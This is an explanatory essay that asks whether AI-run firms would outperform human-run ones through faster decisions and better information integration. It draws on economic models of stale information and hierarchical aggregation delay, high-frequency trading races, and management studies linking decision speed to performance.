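# Decision Speed, Information Integration and the Advantage of AI-Run Firms

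## What are decision latency and information integration, and how could they pay?

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make most of the managerial decisions, whether or not people still do some of the work. One argument for expecting such firms to beat firms run by people has little to do with how clever any single system is. It holds that an AI-run firm would decide faster and would use everything its parts know. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. A central system learns from every customer conversation and engineering decision that its copies have handled, and a good idea spreads through the whole organization at once. (Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.)

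The argument depends on two properties that every firm has to some degree. Decision latency is the time between an event and the firm's response, including the time it takes to notice the event, pass on and combine information about it, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. Information integration means basing one decision on information from many parts of the firm.

### Where the time goes

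Suppose one branch of a chain of shops sells sixty umbrellas on a wet Monday instead of its usual twenty. The till records each sale immediately, but nobody looks until the overnight report arrives on Tuesday. The branch manager writes to head office, where a buyer reads the message on Wednesday. The buyer doesn't yet know whether demand has risen at every branch, in which case the chain needs to order more umbrellas, or only at this one, in which case a van could bring some from the next town. So the buyer spends until Thursday collecting the other branches' sales and the warehouse's stock figures. The weekly order meeting approves a purchase on Friday, and the umbrellas reach the shop on Thursday of the following week.

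In this example, which uses invented times, the process took ten days. Noticing, passing on, combining and deciding took one day each, and carrying out the decision took six. Some of the effort was coordination cost, which is the time, wages and errors involved in getting separate people or agents to act consistently. Coordination costs include the buyer's phone calls and the duplicate order that a second buyer places because nobody mentioned the first.

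Speeding up one stage doesn't necessarily speed up the whole process. If head office could see every sale within a second but still held the order meeting on Friday, the umbrellas would arrive on the same day as before. TDAN's *Business Rules* (2008), a column for data managers, makes this point using a curve from Richard Hackathorn, in which the value of data to a business depends on the time between an event and the action that follows. Three milestones divide that time: the data are ready for analysis, the information reaches someone, and someone acts. The column says managers tend to ask what fresher data would be worth, when they should ask about the delay in what they can do with the data.

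### The loss from stale information

Delay costs the chain money because demand changes while the order is on its way. The loss from stale information comes from changes in the world since a firm gathered its data, regardless of what its rivals do. A simple model estimates the size of this loss.

Let X be the distance of a day's umbrella demand from its normal level. Let V be the variance of X, which is the average of its square, and let r be the correlation between one day's X and the next day's. In a first-order autoregressive process, the simplest model of a quantity that drifts and returns to normal, today's X equals r times yesterday's X plus a fresh shock that nobody could have foreseen. A buyer who knows only the figure from d days ago does best to forecast r^d times that figure. The older the figure, the closer the forecast sits to normal. This forecast accounts for r^(2d) of the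 variance, and the rest is the mean squared error:

error = V(1 − r^(2d))

The formula follows from a proof in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996), where a firm sets its output centrally to meet the demand of many sales offices. The formula also works for delays shorter than a day. Ornee and Sun (2019) derive the same expression for the continuous-time version of the process in *Sampling for Remote Estimation through Queues*. They call the delay the "age of information", the time since the source generated the freshest data the receiver has.

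The table gives the error as a share of V.

| Age of the data | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.0002% | 0.00002% |
| 1 day | 19% | 2% |
| 7 days | 77% | 13% |
| 10 days | 88% | 18% |
| 30 days | 99.8% | 45% |

Cutting a delay from one day to one second can therefore recover at most the one-day loss, which is 19% of V in the faster-changing market and 2% in the slower one. Cutting it further, from a second to a microsecond, recovers practically nothing. If an AI system did all of the umbrella chain's noticing, combining and deciding instantly, delivery would still take six days. The error would fall from 88% of V to 72% if r is 0.9, and from 18% to 11% if r is 0.99.

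None of this means that a day is always short. If r were 0.3, data one day old would already carry an error of 91% of V, and a firm in that position would have good reason to care about hours. What matters is how fast the particular thing changes, which a firm can often estimate from its own records. V also sets a ceiling. A buyer who ignores all the news and orders the normal amount every day has an error of V, so perfect speed can never save more than the cost of that habit. (The formula treats twenty umbrellas too many as being exactly as bad as twenty too few, and real shops may disagree.)

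Retailers seem to have reached a similar conclusion without the algebra. Information Age's *A question of latency*, an old trade-press article, reports that the British department-store chain Debenhams had moved from monthly to weekly updates of its central sales database. It planned to move to daily and eventually near-real-time updates, but its managers thought some delay between sales and stock analysis was acceptable. If r was 0.99, which is a guess, the move to weekly updates would have cut the error from old data just before each update from 45% of V to 13%. Daily updates would have cut it to 2%, and faster updates could have removed only that remainder. The same article reports that the Shaw Group, a construction company, made up-to-the-minute project finances a top priority, so the acceptable delay differs by business.

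### What combining adds, and what it costs

Integration reduces error in a different way. One branch's sales are a noisy sign of what customers want, and the average of many branches is less noisy, provided that the same cause moves them all. Data from another company can also reduce error. In *Information Sharing in Supply Chains*, Cui, Allon and colleagues (2016) added sales data from further down the supply chain to a packaged consumer goods maker's forecasts of incoming orders. The mean squared error fell by between 7.1% and 81.1%, depending on the product. This range is too wide to justify quoting a single figure for the value of shared information.

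Combining takes time, though, and meanwhile the data age. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, put both effects into one equation. Their firm estimates a condition that wanders at random, using n reports that each contain some error. If the firm starts a new estimate every day and each one takes d days to prepare, then

error = (variance of one report's error) / n + d × (variance that each day of change adds)

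Reading more reports shrinks the first term but increases the second, because reading takes time. Suppose a report's error has variance 100, each day of change adds 4, and the office reads one report a day. It does best by reading five reports, for a total error of 20 + 20 = 40. Reading ten would average out more of the reports' error, but the information would be older, and the total would rise to 10 + 40 = 50.

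Now let the office read ten times as fast. If it sticks to five reports, it finishes in half a day and the error drops to 22. But it can do better by reading twenty reports over two days, which brings the error down to 13. So the two advantages that people claim for AI-run firms are hard to separate, since part of the benefit of processing information faster is that it becomes worthwhile to combine more of it. (Delay also tends to grow with the size of the organization, even when many people share the reading.)

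### Races

Everything so far would hold for a firm with no competitors. Now suppose two chains see the same forecast of rain, and the umbrella supplier has one pallet left, which it will sell to whichever chain orders first. A lead of one millisecond works as well as a lead of one day. This income is a prize for acting first, meaning that it goes to whoever acts before the others and so depends on relative speed.

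The purest examples come from high-frequency trading, where automated traders compete to react within microseconds to milliseconds and the fastest gets the trade. When the price of a stock-index future jumps in Chicago, sellers elsewhere are briefly offering related assets at out-of-date prices, and fast traders rush to buy before the sellers can cancel. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, studied such races on the London Stock Exchange, using records that include the failed attempts. In the most common kind of race, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. With a delay of 10 microseconds and r at 0.9 a day, the formula for stale information gives a loss of about two hundred-billionths of V. That loss is too small to justify buying a faster cable, but traders pay for one because the loser of the race gets nothing.

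Aquilina and colleagues point out that someone wins even if every trader sees the news at the same instant and has identical equipment, because the exchange processes orders one at a time. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) propose that exchanges instead collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. A lead of a few microseconds would then rarely matter, even though the news and the assets would be the same, so much of the value of that lead comes from the market's rules.

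The difference also matters when everyone speeds up. If both umbrella chains halve their decision latency, both lose less from acting on stale information. But the same chain still gets the last pallet, even though both have paid for the extra speed.

### Three sources of extra profit

Suppose a chain reorganizes its ordering and earns an extra £1 million a year. The money could come from an efficiency gain, meaning more output or value from the same resources, if less unsold stock sits in the warehouse and fewer customers find umbrellas out of stock. It could be income taken from slower rivals, if the same number of umbrellas reach the same number of people but this chain sells more of them. Or it could come from market power, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level. A chain that sees and matches every price cut within minutes may teach its rivals that cutting prices is pointless.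 The accounts show the same £1 million in each case, but only the efficiency gain makes society as a whole better off. Market power makes it worse off, because some people who would have bought at the competitive price go without.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed how much the private value of information can differ from its social value. In his example, everybody starts with 100 units of corn now and claims to next year's corn that deliver 200 units in state A or 80 units in state B. A claim to one unit costs 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. Someone who alone learns that A is certain can sell the 80 worthless B claims for 40 and buy about 133 more units of A corn, profiting entirely at the expense of the people on the other side of the trade. If everybody gets the same news at the start, prices adjust and everybody eats what they would have eaten anyway,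 so the news is worth nothing.

News does have social value once people can change what they produce. Hirshleifer next lets each person give up one unit of corn today to grow 2.5 units for either A or B. If everybody knows that A is coming, they all plant for A and there is more to eat. If only one person knows, that person still plants for B, because the market pays more for B claims, and sells the useless crop before the news gets out. Reordering umbrellas early resembles planting for A because it puts real goods where people want them, while buying shares a microsecond early looks much more like trading claims. How these two uses of information balance in actual asset markets is still an open question. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) describe growing concern about the social value of cheaper information in those markets and call the welfare effects of the proposed remedies largely unexplored.

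Researchers seldom observe the source of a firm's profit directly. They use measures such as productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined), margin (profit as a share of sales), market share and growth. An efficiency gain should raise productivity. Taking income from rivals raises a firm's margin and market share and lowers theirs, while market power raises margins but leads customers to buy less. These measures can mislead because researchers often have to count output in money, which makes a firm that has only raised its prices look more productive. Growth is the hardest to interpret, since profit from any of the three sources can fund it.

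### Correlation and cause

If a survey finds that companies which decide quickly are also more profitable, speed may be only one of several possible reasons. The profit may have come first, since profitable companies can afford better systems and staff, which help them decide quickly. Good managers may also decide quickly but make their companies profitable in other ways. The survey would also miss companies that decided quickly, got it wrong and closed.

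Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in a revised version of their paper, discuss a correlation of this kind, found by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt. Firms with a higher demand for information technology also left more decisions to lower-level employees. Van Zandt and Radner suggest that firms in fast-changing markets respond by doing both, so the correlation need not mean that computers push decisions downward. Fast-changing markets could also produce a correlation between speed and profit if they happened to be more lucrative.

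Even if faster decisions do raise a firm's profits, that would not show where the extra profit comes from. Earlier research found that relatively faster high-frequency traders earn significantly more, but Aquilina and colleagues note that it did not establish how much of that profit comes from winning races to trade first. Stronger evidence would require a change in speed unrelated to how well a firm was run, such as a new telegraph cable reaching one port before another, and data on prices and quantities as well as profits.

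## Why do larger organizations take longer to decide?

The buyer in the umbrella chain spent a day collecting figures from the other branches. A chain with a hundred times as many branches could hire a hundred times as many buyers, but the decision would still take longer, because someone has to combine all their results.

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, treated this delay as a reason to leave many decisions to the people who already have the relevant knowledge. He was arguing against the central planning of whole economies. Much useful knowledge, he wrote, concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Such knowledge loses its value unless someone acts on it promptly, so Hayek wanted the "man on the spot" to decide, rather than a central board that has to collect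 everybody's knowledge before issuing orders.

He also saw that the man on the spot needs to know something about the rest of the world. In a market, prices provide much of this information. If a tin mine closes, tin gets more expensive and factories use less of it, without knowing why the price rose. A branch manager who wants more umbrellas usually has no such price to consult, because the warehouse doesn't auction its stock to the branches, so somebody has to gather reports from them.

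### The fastest way to add up reports

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, worked out how quickly a group can do this. He treated managers as information processors of limited capacity. Suppose that N branches each send in one sales figure and P managers have to produce the total. In one unit of time, a manager can take in one item, which is either a branch's figure or a colleague's subtotal, and add it to a running total. The shortest possible delay is

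delay = floor(N / P) + ceil(log2(P + N mod P))

where floor rounds down, ceil rounds up, and N mod P is the remainder after dividing N by P.

With 40 figures, one manager needs 40 units of time. Eight managers need only eight. Each reads five figures, which takes five units and leaves eight subtotals. In the sixth unit, four of the managers each take in a colleague's subtotal, leaving four. The seventh unit leaves two and the eighth leaves one. (If the figures don't divide evenly, the leftover ones join the subtotals in the second stage, which is why the remainder appears inside the logarithm.)

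Four more managers would cut the delay to seven units, but no number of managers could cut it to six. A manager's running total contains one figure after the first unit, and the number of figures in any total can at most double with each unit after that. A total can therefore contain at most 32 figures after six units and 64 after seven.

| Figures to add | Delay with one manager | Shortest delay with any number of managers |
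|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 7 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 17 |
| 40 million | 40 million | 27 |

So the delay grows with the logarithm of N however many people the firm hires, but it grows slowly. A perfectly organized firm with a thousand times as many branches would take less than two and a half times as long. If a large company takes months to decide something that a small one settles in a day, aggregation alone is a poor explanation. Its managers may be waiting for the next meeting or may have organized the work badly.

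The way managers are organized greatly affects decision time, even in this simple model. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, compared Radner's arrangement, in which even the top manager starts by reading raw figures, with more familiar hierarchies. Suppose eight managers must process 56 figures. If seven subordinates read eight figures each while their boss waits, and the boss then reads their reports, they take 8 + 7 = 15 units of time. Radner's arrangement takes 7 + 3 = 10.

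Schulte and Grüner were mainly interested in mistakes. In their model, managers look for the best project by comparing two at a time, and sometimes discard the better one. If each comparison is right 90% of the time, a single manager has a 22% chance of picking the best of 40 projects, while eight managers in Radner's arrangement have a 55% chance. When the best project comes up early, a lone manager may have to judge it correctly dozens of times in a row, whereas no project in the group goes through more than seven comparisons. Dividing the work improves both speed and accuracy here, but requires more managers.

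A firm may also need more managers just to keep up with incoming work. Van Zandt and Radner find this reason for adding managers in several models where new tasks keep arriving, including Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont's 1994 model.

### Why a large firm can't simply copy small ones

Delay may help explain why one firm doesn't take over each industry. A large manufacturer can build ten copies of a small manufacturer's factory, so its costs per unit should be no higher. The economist Nicholas Kaldor suggested in 1934 that coordination limits the size of firms, since every decision has to pass through "a single brain". Van Zandt and Radner also conclude that coordination is the obstacle, but for a different reason. In their model, a firm can hire any number of people to process information, but combining what they know takes time.

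They identify three effects of size. Pooling independent risks helps large firms, because a surprisingly good day at one branch partly cancels a bad day at another. Sharing information also helps, because what the firm learns from one branch may improve its forecast for the rest, and it has to acquire that knowledge only once. Aggregation delay hurts large firms, because a decision can use only a limited amount of recent information, so including fresh news about one branch leaves less room for fresh news about another.

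If many firms each have to choose the better of two projects, and a manager can compare two projects in a day, every firm finishes in a day. If n of these firms merge and want to find the best half of all their projects, the merged company needs more than log2(n) days. Even with more than enough managers, it can't make all the comparisons at the same time, because which projects to compare next depends on the earlier results.

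The same delay arises if the large firm copies small firms inside itself. Each of ten divisions could forecast its own demand as quickly as a small firm does, but a head office that sets total output has to add the ten forecasts together. By the time it finishes, they are older than the ones the small firms would have used. If the head office instead lets each division set its own output, the firm becomes, by Van Zandt and Radner's definition, ten firms with the same owner.

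### When size helps

Whether large firms do better than small ones depends on what makes demand change and how much errors cost. Van Zandt and Radner compare their model with a benchmark in which information may cost money but processing it takes no time.

| Demand at the branches | What an error costs | If processing is instant | If processing takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves together, partly unpredictably | The square of the firm's total error | Large firms eventually do worse | Large firms eventually do worse |
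| Independent | The square of the firm's total error | Size makes no difference | Large firms eventually do worse |
| A shared trend plus pure noise at each branch | Depends on the error per branch | Large firms do better | Large firms do better |
| A shared trend plus a local trend at each branch | Depends on the error per branch | Large firms do better | Large firms can do worse |

A larger organization need not take longer to decide when its branches differ only by noise. If the weather drives umbrella sales everywhere and the rest is luck, a chain of a thousand branches can read as few reports as a chain of ten, make the same forecast of the weather and scale up the order. Once each branch has its own trend worth following, the large chain has to either ignore most of its branches or use old figures for them. Making processing instant changes the result only in the two rows where local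 conditions are worth tracking separately and errors would not make the large firm fail anyway.

Delegating the reading doesn't always help either. A manager who reads a subordinate's report could have spent that time on newer information. Van Zandt and Radner compare the choice to one between reading today's newspaper and listening to someone summarize the last five days' news. They construct an example in which a manager working alone makes the best forecasts, even though adding more managers would cost nothing.

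### Faster change and smaller hierarchies

Real companies make decisions in more than one place. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt, 2002), a draft in which some steps rest on numerical checks, models this. Head office divides a resource such as inventory among regional offices, which divide what they receive among the shops. Each regional office has fewer reports to combine than head office does, so it can use more recent information.

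As the firm grows, head office's information gets older and its decisions are worth less, but its staff cost as much as ever for each office below it. Eventually the firm would do better to close head office and split up. Van Zandt derives a ceiling on the number of shops:

maximum size = (w / s)^(1 / ln b)

Here w is the cost of a manager's time for one task, s measures how much the shops' needs fluctuate, and b is the correlation between old and new information over the time one task takes. If w is half of s, the ceiling is about 720 shops when b is 0.9, but 22 when conditions change faster and b is 0.8. The best size may be well below the ceiling. When conditions change faster, the firm also leaves more decisions to its lower offices.

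Faster managers have the opposite effect. If managers work twice as fast and each task costs the same as before, the ceiling is squared, rising from 22 shops to about 500. If their time costs nothing, there is no ceiling, because even a head office with very old information adds a little value. This could help a firm run by cheap, fast AI systems, but Van Zandt points out that faster information processing also makes each firm's competitive environment change faster. If the environment also changed twice as fast, the ceiling would return to 22.

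Meagher and colleagues study a separate question, how many managers a firm of fixed size should employ. They find that if managers cost nothing, the best number falls steadily as the environment changes faster. If the firm has to pay them, the best number is highest at a moderate rate of change. When little changes, a small staff can keep up, and when the environment changes quickly, more analysis would be out of date before anyone could use it.

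### Passing hard problems upward

Besides adding up sales figures, managers solve problems that their workers can't. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) models a firm in which workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who has learned to solve the rare ones too. This saves the firm from training everybody to do everything, but each question takes up some of the manager's time.

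Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2010) set out a simple model in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. If workers can solve a share F of their problems and answering a question takes h units of a manager's time, one manager can supervise 1 / (h(1 − F)) workers. If F is 80% and h is 0.25, that is 20 workers. If better software makes it easier to look things up and workers learn to solve 90% of their problems, they make more decisions themselves and the manager can supervise 40 of them.

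Easier communication has the opposite effect. If h halves, asking becomes more worthwhile relative to learning, and the firm might train workers to solve only 60% of their problems. The manager then makes more of the decisions but still supervises 20 people. The effect of information technology on who decides therefore depends on whether it makes it easier to find an answer or to ask somebody else.

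In a 2014 paper in *Management Science*, Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without head office's approval, and who really decided on hiring, new products and marketing. The researchers then matched the answers to records of each firm's software. They treated enterprise resource planning systems, which put a company's data on orders, stocks and finances into one database, as a sign of easier access to information, and leased data lines between sites as a sign of easier communication.

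Across 948 firms, plant managers had 0.12 standard deviations more autonomy where there was a planning system and 0.11 less where there was a data network, after adjusting for size, industry, country and workers' education. Factory workers had more autonomy in firms with software for computer-aided design and manufacturing. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to control both the pace of work and the division of tasks, which workers did in 8% of firms overall. Their managers also had about 17% more people reporting to them. These results are less certain because only about 2% of the firms had the software, and the estimate for workers' autonomy narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. Workers had slightly less autonomy in firms with networks, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

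A planning system can also carry messages, but fewer managers report that it speeds up communication than that it improves information. When Bloom and colleagues surveyed IT managers at 431 firms, about three quarters said that their planning system gave top management more and better information, while only about a third said that it sped up communication from the top.

The correlations could still reflect other differences between the firms, so the researchers used two sources of variation that should have little to do with how a firm delegates. One was distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the largest maker of planning systems, started. The other was the national price of leased lines, which matters most in industries that depend on networks. Both effects kept their direction but became about ten times as large as the simple estimates for the same 161 firms. In these estimates,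 planning systems raised autonomy by 1.6 standard deviations and networks lowered it by 2.1. Effects that large are hard to believe from such a small sample, so the directions are more reliable than the sizes. The study also measured only who made decisions, not their speed or quality.

In all these models, everyone in the firm wants the same thing. In practice, a branch manager whose bonus depends on sales may exaggerate demand to get more stock, and head office may make a decision itself because it doesn't trust the branch. To check whether performance pay explained their results, Bloom and colleagues adjusted for the share of plant managers' pay that came as a bonus. Both main estimates were almost unchanged, although that share is only a rough measure of conflicting interests.

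### Which limits are human

Human abilities determine how long each step takes and how much a manager can combine in it. Van Zandt and Radner show that, in general, if each step combines at most k items, a decision made after m steps can depend on at most k^m items from the start of the process, no matter how many managers there are.

Suppose the chain has 40,000 reports. If people combine two at a time, they need 16 steps. (Radner's count of 17 includes a unit for reading the first figure.) If each step takes an hour and they work around the clock, the total is 16 hours old when it arrives. With a day-to-day correlation of 0.9, the loss from stale information is then about 13% of the variance of demand. An AI system that could combine 200 reports per second would need two one-second steps, and the loss would be almost zero. Most of that improvement comes from removing the limits of human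 reading speed and attention.

The remaining delay comes from aggregation itself. The second step can't start until the first has produced something to combine, so extra processors can't remove the wait. As long as each step takes some time and can combine only a limited number of inputs, the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of reports. An increase from two seconds to three doesn't matter to a retailer, but it could ruin a firm in a market where microseconds decide who gets a trade.

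Garicano's hierarchy depends more heavily on human limits, because training each new worker costs money. If a firm could copy everything one AI system had learned into all the others for almost nothing, the systems would have few hard problems left to pass upward. But the same firm could probably send questions to a central system very cheaply, which favors central control. The model alone isn't enough to determine which effect would be larger. We would need experiments with teams of AI agents to measure what their communication costs.

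Hayek raised another difficulty, which faster reading doesn't solve. He thought some knowledge could never reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. For example, a branch manager may know that Monday's customers bought umbrellas only because the bus shelter outside was closed. If nobody records that, head office could still order too many umbrellas, even if it can read every report in a second.

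## Do companies whose managers decide faster perform better?

Companies whose managers decide faster perform slightly better on average, but it is unclear whether speed is the reason. Most of the research consists of interviews and surveys about strategic decisions, such as whether to launch a product or form an alliance. A company makes few of these and may take months over each, so researchers have much less data than they would for routine decisions such as ordering stock.

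### Eight computer makers

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) studied eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when IBM was entering the market and the technology was changing quickly. Eisenhardt's team interviewed every top manager and reconstructed one or two major decisions at each firm. She timed each decision from the first deliberate action, such as scheduling a meeting, until the managers committed themselves to act. This measure leaves out two parts of decision latency, the time before anyone reacted to the problem and the time needed to carry out the decision.

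Four of the firms took between six weeks and four months, and the other four took between six and eighteen months. (Eisenhardt gives averages of 2.8 and 14 months, though the durations she lists for individual decisions average 2.4 and 12.)

Eisenhardt found that fast teams used more information than slow ones, although earlier researchers had expected them to save time by using less. The fast teams tracked bookings, cash, stock and competitors' moves with almost no delay, and held an average of 2.5 regular operations meetings a week, compared with one at the slow firms. One slow firm also gathered plenty of information, but spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends.

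This seems to conflict with the models in which every extra report adds to the delay, but the fast teams had probably done their reading before the decision came up. A manager who checks the cash position every day doesn't need a week to find it out, and Eisenhardt's measure of decision time doesn't include the daily checking.

Fast teams also considered more alternatives at once. When a cash model predicted a shortfall at a firm that Eisenhardt calls Zap, its managers looked into bank loans, venture capital and going public while they negotiated with several possible partners. Their first-choice partner withdrew, so the president made a deal with the second. The decision took three months. Presidential, one of the slow firms, spent nine months on a single product idea. When the idea fell through, the firm had no alternative ready and spent five more months looking for one.

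All four fast firms grew strongly in the following year. Of the slow firms, Neutron went bankrupt, Presidential's sales fell by 30%, and Alpha's sales fell slightly, although it became profitable. Omicron's sales rose by 50% after it hired a new chief executive, who seemed to decide faster than his predecessor but also made other changes.

Eisenhardt calls this evidence "tenuous", and it depends on the year. In 1984 two of the fast firms, a new venture and a company that had recently replaced its chief executive, lost more per dollar of sales than any of the slow firms. The comparison also doesn't show where the more successful firms' income came from. Neutron's finance chief said that competitors had already signed up the big customers and distributors by the time his firm moved, so part of the benefit of speed may have come from winning sales before slower rivals acted.

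### Larger samples

The microcomputer industry was an extreme case, and the link between fast decisions and performance may not hold elsewhere. In 1991 Judge and Miller reported that fast decisions were associated with higher performance only in fast-changing industries. In all the industries they studied, managers who considered many alternatives at once tended to decide faster.

The loss from stale information could produce this pattern. Suppose a strategy is only as good as its market data, and the age of the data equals the length of the decision process. If the correlation between market conditions in one month and the next is 0.9, cutting the process from 14 months to 2.8 reduces the error from 95% of the variance to 45%. If the correlation is 0.999, the error falls from 3% to about half a percent, a difference that would be hard to notice.

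*Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (Baum and Wally, 2003) collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000. Fast decision-making predicted later growth and profit, which makes it less likely that the profit simply came first. But the study used hypothetical choices, so the results may reflect how quickly an executive settles an invented case more than how quickly the company acts. Baum and Wally also fitted a model in which market conditions and firm structure affect speed, which in turn affects performance. Even if the data fit this model, they may also fit other chains of causes.

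*Fast or Slow?* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest summary, combining 239 results from 127 studies. The average effect on performance was 0.21 for making decisions faster, 0.22 for carrying them out faster and 0.10 for responding faster to competitors. All three effects varied with the setting and the research method.

These figures are almost certainly correlations, which is what such summaries in management research usually report. *Knowledge Problems and Entrepreneurial Strategy* (Jin, 2023) separately combined studies of entrepreneurship and also found an average correlation of 0.21 between decision speed and performance, after correcting for measurement error.

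A correlation of 0.21 means that differences in decision speed account for about 4% of the variance in performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, a firm that decides faster than 84% of its peers can expect to perform better than about 58% of them. Of two firms picked at random, the faster one would do better about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if speed and performance were unrelated.

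Even so, many managers would welcome an effect of this size. If profit margins in an industry have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a firm one standard deviation faster than average would have an expected margin 2.1 points higher. But this compares different firms, and a slow firm that speeds up may not gain the same 2.1 points. The figure is also weak evidence about a firm run by AI systems that settle such questions in an hour, since the managers in these samples often took weeks or months.

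Jin also looked at comprehensiveness, meaning how thoroughly a firm generates and analyzes its options. It had a correlation of 0.34 with performance, higher than speed's, although the margins of error overlap. The benefit came mostly from working through many possible options, while searching the market for more information seemed to help much less. The correlation is therefore weaker support for information integration than it may seem.

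### Other explanations for the correlation

Good management may explain part of the correlation, since good managers may both decide faster and run their firms better. *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making* (Wally and Baum, 1994) found that chief executives with higher cognitive ability made faster decisions in a sample of 151 firms. Market growth could also explain part of it, because executives tend to decide faster when opportunities are plentiful, and firms in growing markets grow more easily regardless of how fast their managers decide.

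Surveys can also exaggerate the link between speed and performance. Many ask managers how fast they decide, and if the same manager also rates the company's performance, a general feeling that things are going well can raise both answers. The wording of a question can also allow the outcome to influence the speed rating. One common item asks whether a decision took "too long" compared with rivals, and a manager whose product arrived after everyone else's is likely to say yes.

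Wally and Baum also found that fast deciders were more tolerant of risk, which matters because bankrupt firms don't answer surveys. Suppose that 30 out of 100 fast firms go bankrupt and the rest earn 10% on their capital, while 10 out of 100 slow firms go bankrupt and the rest earn 8%. A survey of the survivors would show that fast firms are more profitable. But an investor who put equal amounts into all the fast firms, and got nothing back from the bankrupt ones, would have lost 23%, compared with about 3% for the slow firms.

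These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that the problem is real. *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2005 study by Forbes in which new firms that made fast strategic decisions were less likely to survive. It also cites a 2002 case study by Perlow and colleagues of a company that made decisions faster and faster until it went bankrupt.

### Speed and the quality of decisions

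Shepherd and colleagues tried to avoid some of these problems by studying single decisions. They sent questionnaires to two senior managers at each of 236 British firms. The 117 firms that gave complete answers had between 50 and 489 employees. One manager rated how quickly the firm had made a particular decision, and the other rated how well it had turned out.

On average, speed had no clear relationship with quality. A statistical model that included the firm's size, past profits and way of making decisions explained 25% of the variance in quality, and adding speed raised this to 26%. The share rose to 38% when the model also let the effect of speed depend on how fast the market changed and on whether it was rich in opportunities or so hostile that one false step could ruin the company.

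| Market | Rich in opportunities | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing | Faster decisions were better (p < 0.001) | Faster decisions were worse (p = 0.03) |
| Slow-changing | No clear relationship (p = 0.08) | No clear relationship (p = 0.39) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed. Shepherd and colleagues suggest that a firm in a rich market can afford to correct its mistakes, and that its rivals are busy with their own opportunities. In a hostile market, rivals quickly copy whatever works, and a firm that guessed wrong may not have the money for a second attempt.

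This may explain why earlier studies of fast-changing markets disagreed, but the table divides a small sample into narrow categories. The manager who rated a decision's speed also rated the market, and a decision that went badly could make the market look more hostile in retrospect. The study has only one observation per firm, so it can't rule out that some decisions were both slow and poor because they were difficult.

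Chess offers a much larger sample of difficult decisions. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analyzed more than 215,000 moves by professional players and compared each with a chess engine's choice. In games with long time limits, a player was about 2 percentage points less likely to play the best move for every extra minute spent on it. They compared moves by the same player in the same game, so the result can't simply reflect better players being faster.

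Sunde and colleagues suggest that professional chess players think longest about the moves they find hardest, and more often get those wrong. This is more plausible than the idea that thinking makes them play worse. Longer thinking still went with worse moves after the researchers adjusted for several measures of difficulty, but a position can be hard for a particular player in ways that a computer doesn't measure.

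The same thing could happen in a company. Suppose that managers get easy decisions right 90% of the time after one week. They would get hard ones right only 40% of the time after a week, but they spend ten weeks on them and get 60% right. The slow decisions look worse, even though the extra nine weeks improved them. A firm that saw this correlation and settled everything within a week would make more mistakes. (There is a similar risk with AI models. In *StreamDecisionBench* (2026), which tests language models on changing streams of text, turning off reasoning made two models about a second faster, but only the one that stayed fairly accurate improved its overall score.)

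A 2023 study by Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, *Fast and high-quality decision-making*, combines data on 117 strategic decisions with six interviews. It argues that managers who constantly share information make faster and better decisions because they reach a common understanding sooner and waste less time on office politics. If so, better information sharing could improve a firm's results, and the faster decisions would be partly a side effect.

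### The cost of hurrying

Once a firm has made a decision, it still has to carry it out. In *The Right Speed and Its Value*, Pacheco-de-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung (2015) studied this stage using data on investments in oil and gas facilities from 1996 to 2005. A company that builds slowly loses revenue while it waits, but building faster costs more, so the best speed is usually somewhere in between.

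For example, suppose that each month of construction loses $5 million in revenue and that finishing in T months adds $2,000 million / T in costs for overtime and rushed deliveries. Then, in millions of dollars,

total cost = 5T + 2,000 / T

The company's cheapest schedule is 20 months, at a total cost of $200 million. A more capable competitor, whose cost of hurrying is only 1,000 / T, has a cheapest schedule of about 14 months, at a total cost of $141 million. If the first company copies that schedule without the competitor's abilities, its cost rises to $213 million.

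Pacheco-de-Almeida and colleagues draw roughly this distinction. They find that a firm's value rises with its underlying ability to build quickly, not with its speed compared with competitors. In an earlier working paper, *Speed and Tobin's Q*, Pacheco-de-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung (2008) found that firms whose abilities let them finish 5%, or one month, sooner than the industry norm had a market value $214.3 million higher on average. Investors may partly be paying for good management in general, which is hard to separate from the ability to build quickly. But if the benefit doesn't depend on being ahead of competitors, more of it probably comes from efficiency and less from acting first.

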